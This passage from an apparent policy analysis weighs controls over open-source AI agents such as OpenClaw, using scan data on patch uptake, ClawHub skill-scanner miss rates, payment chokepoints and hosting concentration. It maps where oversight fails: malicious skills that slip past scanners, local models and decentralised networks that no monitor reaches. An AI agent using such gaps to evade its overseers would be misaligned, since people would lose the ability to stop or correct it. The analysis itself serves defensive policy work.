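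|---|---|---|
| equally risky | 19% | 11% |
| 5 times | 42% | 36% |
| 10 times | 57% | 53% |
| 100 times | 93% | 92% |

At the bottom of the table, the extra control achieves almost nothing.

In the earlier mixture, the riskiest 0.1% of agents cause about 91% of the failures, so a control that misses them is even less effective. If it prevents 90% of failures among the other 99.9% of agents, about 92% of all failures remain. A control that reached only the riskiest 0.1% and prevented 90% of their failures would prevent about 82% of all failures.

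Coverage also depends on the harm. A spending limit on agents that can pay may reach only a fifth of the population, but it could reach every agent capable of an unauthorised payment. The same limit does not cover leaked emails.

### Software updates

On 29 January 2026, OpenClaw's developers released a version that fixed three serious flaws. One let an attacker take over an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. The project took its current name around the same time, so the name in the title of an instance's control page shows roughly whether the owner has updated since.

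On 3 February, 8.8% of 17,470 exposed instances had the new title, according to *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io. The company mistakes the old names for separate projects, but this doesn't affect the counts. The share was 22.0% in SecurityScorecard's scan, published on 9 February, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an outside review of the firm's findings. So about 78% of exposed instances still ran old software up to eleven days after the fix.

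The increase from 8.8% to 22.0% doesn't show how many owners updated, because the population was growing fast and most newcomers would presumably install the latest version. Some newcomers did not, since Bitsight's daily scans show the number of Moltbot instances still rising after the project had dropped that name.

It is less clear how many instances an attacker could have taken over. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of the 40,214 instances it found, or 32%. The firm's own article gives 35.4% and SiliconANGLE reports 63%, so the percentages must use different totals. Li and colleagues give a second-hand figure of more than 15,000 for late March, which suggests that the number had not fallen much.

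A longer record exists for Ollama, a similar program that many owners use to run models themselves. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet almost every day for a year for servers running it. For each of five security fixes, they tracked the addresses that had an older version when the fix came out, or when their version records began. By February 2026, 0.43–2.90% of those addresses had a fixed version, 30–65% had disappeared, and nearly all the rest still had an old version.

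The overall figures looked much better. After one fix, the share of servers with a vulnerable version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. But for each fix, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appeared with a version older than that fix. For the oldest flaw, the vulnerable share rose from 7.9% to 9.3%.

The true rate of updating is probably higher than 2.90%, because an owner who moves to a new server with new software is counted as one disappearance and one arrival rather than as an update. Even so, a falling share of old versions is poor evidence that owners are repairing their systems.

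People are much more likely to upgrade their software when a flaw alarms them. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports Censys's data on Cleo, a file-transfer program for companies. In a typical month, 1.9% of Cleo servers moved to a newer version. After the disclosure of a critical flaw, the rate rose to 38.4%, and after a further fix and reports of real attacks, 63% upgraded by January 2025. Cleo's customers are businesses, many with staff whose job is to install such fixes, whereas the parent from the school example might never hear about the flaw.

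A fix that works completely has d = 1, so the share of failures that remain depends only on coverage. At Cleo's 63% coverage, 37% of the failures remain. At Ollama's rates, 97% or more remain among the servers that needed the fix, excluding those that shut down.

Keeping OpenClaw up to date also takes its owners a lot of work. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 published security advisories between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day. An owner who updated once a month would have been about 170 advisories behind just before each update. Automatic updates would solve most of this problem but could spread a faulty version.

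### Skill registries

A registry can check a skill once, before thousands of owners install it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three snapshots of ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. The number of skills rose from 33,399 in March to 65,175 in June, nearly doubling in 91 days. Growth then slowed, and the July snapshot had 68,096.

Downloads were much more concentrated than listings. The top tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads, and the top 1% received 21.36%. If human reviewers checked the 650 or so most popular skills, they would cover about a fifth of downloads. To reach almost half, they would need to check about 6,500. (A download doesn't show that anybody still uses the skill, so these are rough measures of coverage.)

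The remaining half is hard to reach this way because it is spread over more than 58,000 skills. Other users provide little help in spotting bad skills, since about 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could analyse, 85% contained text suggesting privileged actions, such as running commands or using the network. Such text is normal in useful skills, so it can't by itself identify a bad one.

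ClawHub therefore depends heavily on three automated scanners. One uses a language model, another looks for suspicious patterns without running the skill, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus programs. To test the scanners, two people with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged 69 as needing human review, a broader category than malicious skills because it includes concerns about privacy or money.

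| Scanner | Listings with a result | Problem skills caught | Problem skills left (1 − cd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| language model | 99.42% | 61.06% | 39% |
| VirusTotal | 97.19% | 25.11% | 76% |
| pattern matching | 97.80% | 21.67% | 79% |

Coverage is nearly complete for all three, so almost the whole gap comes from problems that a scanner sees and fails to recognise.

Using all three scanners catches only slightly more problem skills than using the language model alone. The published rates imply that the three together missed about 35% of the problem skills, or 37 of roughly 107 in the pool of 276 from which the sample came. The language model alone missed 39%. If the scanners' mistakes were independent, the three together would have missed only 23%. Using all three would also give the registry many more false alarms. At least one scanner flagged 122 skills in the pool, and about 52 of those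 did not need review.

The pool is small and includes only skills that had not changed since March, so the rates for the whole registry could be quite different. The measured rates also give the share of bad skills caught, not the share of harm prevented. A scanner that caught the few popular bad skills but missed hundreds that nobody installs would prevent a larger share of the harm than its catch rate suggests.

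A registry also can't check skills that owners get elsewhere or that agents write for themselves. Removing a listing stops new downloads but leaves installed copies in place. To reach those, OpenClaw would need a way to warn owners or disable a skill remotely, which would give its developers more central control than they have now.

Outside checks have also become harder. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of skill files went offline and the registry stopped showing the text of users' comments.

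### What the spam studies suggest about payment

The best evidence for payment as a chokepoint comes from email spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) followed links in spam for three months and placed more than a hundred orders to trace the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and software in the study. A seller could replace a blocked web address cheaply within minutes, but replacing a bank took much longer and cost more.

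*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) covers two years in which brand owners placed test orders and complained to the card networks. Many sellers lost their accounts, and the trade in counterfeit software suffered badly. Some illegal pharmacies coped by changing banks and rejecting orders from suspected investigators. The test orders and complaints worked, but someone had to keep making them.

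This approach would probably work less well with agents. Spammers were vulnerable because few banks would accept payments for a seller of fake medicines. When an agent pays a fake invoice, the money comes from its owner's bank, which could be any of thousands. There are still only a few card networks, and the fraudster still needs an account to receive the money, so checking new or suspicious recipients may be more useful than checking agents.

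Cryptocurrency weakens the comparison further. Spammers had to sell to ordinary people, who had cards and would rarely bother to buy cryptocurrency for one order. An agent with a funded wallet can pay in cryptocurrency directly.

Strict card checks will cover fewer payments if they push owners towards crypto. Suppose a mild card check reaches 90% of agent payments and stops 80% of the bad ones it reaches, so 28% of all bad payments get through. A stricter check stops 95% of the bad payments it reaches, but so many owners switch to crypto that it reaches only 70% of payments, and 33.5% of bad payments get through. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how readily owners would switch.

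Many failures involve no payment. If half of all harm involves a payment, and 80% of those payments go through cards, a card check has a coverage of 0.4 for all harm. Even if it stops 90% of the bad card payments, 64% of the harm remains. Limits on single purchases also don't prevent an agent from slowly building up wealth, a problem that Hadfield and colleagues say current payment protocols don't address.

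I would not conclude from this that payment checks are weak.

 For unauthorised card payments, where the network sees every transaction, they probably have better coverage than any other control.

### Hosted, local and decentralised agents

An agent's framework and its model can run on different companies' machines. If the framework runs on a rented server, the company that rents it out can contact the customer or switch the machine off. The company that hosts the model can refuse the agent's requests.

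Scans suggest that the framework's hosting is highly concentrated. Hunt.io examined 2,500 of the addresses it had found and traced 98.6% to commercial hosting networks. DigitalOcean, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent accounted for about 74%. In the 31 March count from CyberDesserts, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu hosted about half of the 63,070 instances. A warning from a few companies could therefore reach most exposed instances within days.

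But these figures describe only instances that a scanner can see, and the scans can't show where the others run. If one instance in ten is exposed and all the others run at home, hosting companies reach about 10% of the population. If the others mostly run on rented servers behind encrypted tunnels, hosting companies could reach more than 90%.

Even the number of exposed instances depends on the period the count covers. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 different Ollama addresses in a year, but only about 13,000 on an average day. A list that keeps old entries would therefore overstate the current population more than tenfold. This might explain why one public list has 605,904 OpenClaw instances while Censys's data gave 63,070. Hinton's article supports the lower range. It reports that in July 2026 Censys found 113,926 exposed servers running n8n, an automation program, and that this was more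 than twice the number for OpenClaw, which means OpenClaw had fewer than 57,000.

There is even less evidence about where the models run. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments among business agents, according to the insurance study by Trout and colleagues. If those providers also served 80% of open agents and stopped 90% of the failures they saw, 28% of failures would remain. If they served only half of open agents, 55% would remain. The actual share is unknown, and owners who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to use local models.

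The Ollama scans confirm that many people run their own models, but not how many use them for agents. On the last day of scanning, 16,059 servers were exposed, 53% more than a year earlier. By January 2026, about 6,400 of them offered a model with only 135 million parameters, a sixtieth of the size of the small home model in the earlier cost estimate, and few people would trust a model that small with their email. But the scans also miss most ordinary home use, because Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

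Some people who run their own models do so through hosting companies. Ten of these companies accounted for 46.69% of the Ollama observations, which count each server once for each day it was online. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that hosting companies such as these notify customers whose servers are open to the internet. They think this would work better than contacting owners one by one, because so many servers come and go. They look to the software's developers for safer defaults.

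Decentralised networks, which run agents on strangers' hardware, are the hardest for a control to reach. Hu and Rong give io.net, Render Network and Phala as examples. It is unclear how many agents use such networks. If they run 1% of all agents, those agents would cause about 1% of failures at ordinary failure rates, but about half if they failed 100 times as often as the rest.

### The controls compared

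Besides reaching many agents, a control has to act before the damage happens, and someone needs to be able to undo it when it blocks the wrong agent.

| Control | Coverage | Speed | Can someone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| software fix | owners who install it: under 3% of old Ollama servers, 63% for Cleo | weeks or months, and never for some owners | yes, with another update | good for similar software, two early snapshots for OpenClaw |
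| registry scanning | 97–99% of ClawHub listings, but no skills from elsewhere | immediate for new downloads, little effect on installed copies | yes, by restoring the listing | one audit of 180 skills |
| card payment checks | card payments only | seconds | yes, by approving the payment or lifting a freeze | strong for spam, little for agents |
| refusal by a model host | agents on that host's models, share unknown | immediate once the host notices a problem | yes, by restoring access | figures for business agents only |
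| action by server companies | nearly all exposed instances in one sample, unknown share of the rest | probably hours or days | yes, by restarting the server, though interrupted work may be lost | several scans, all limited to exposed instances |
| release rules for model weights | all copies of future models from developers who comply, no earlier models | before the first copy runs | a developer can release a withheld model later, but can't recall a released one | experiments on safeguards, little on agents in use |
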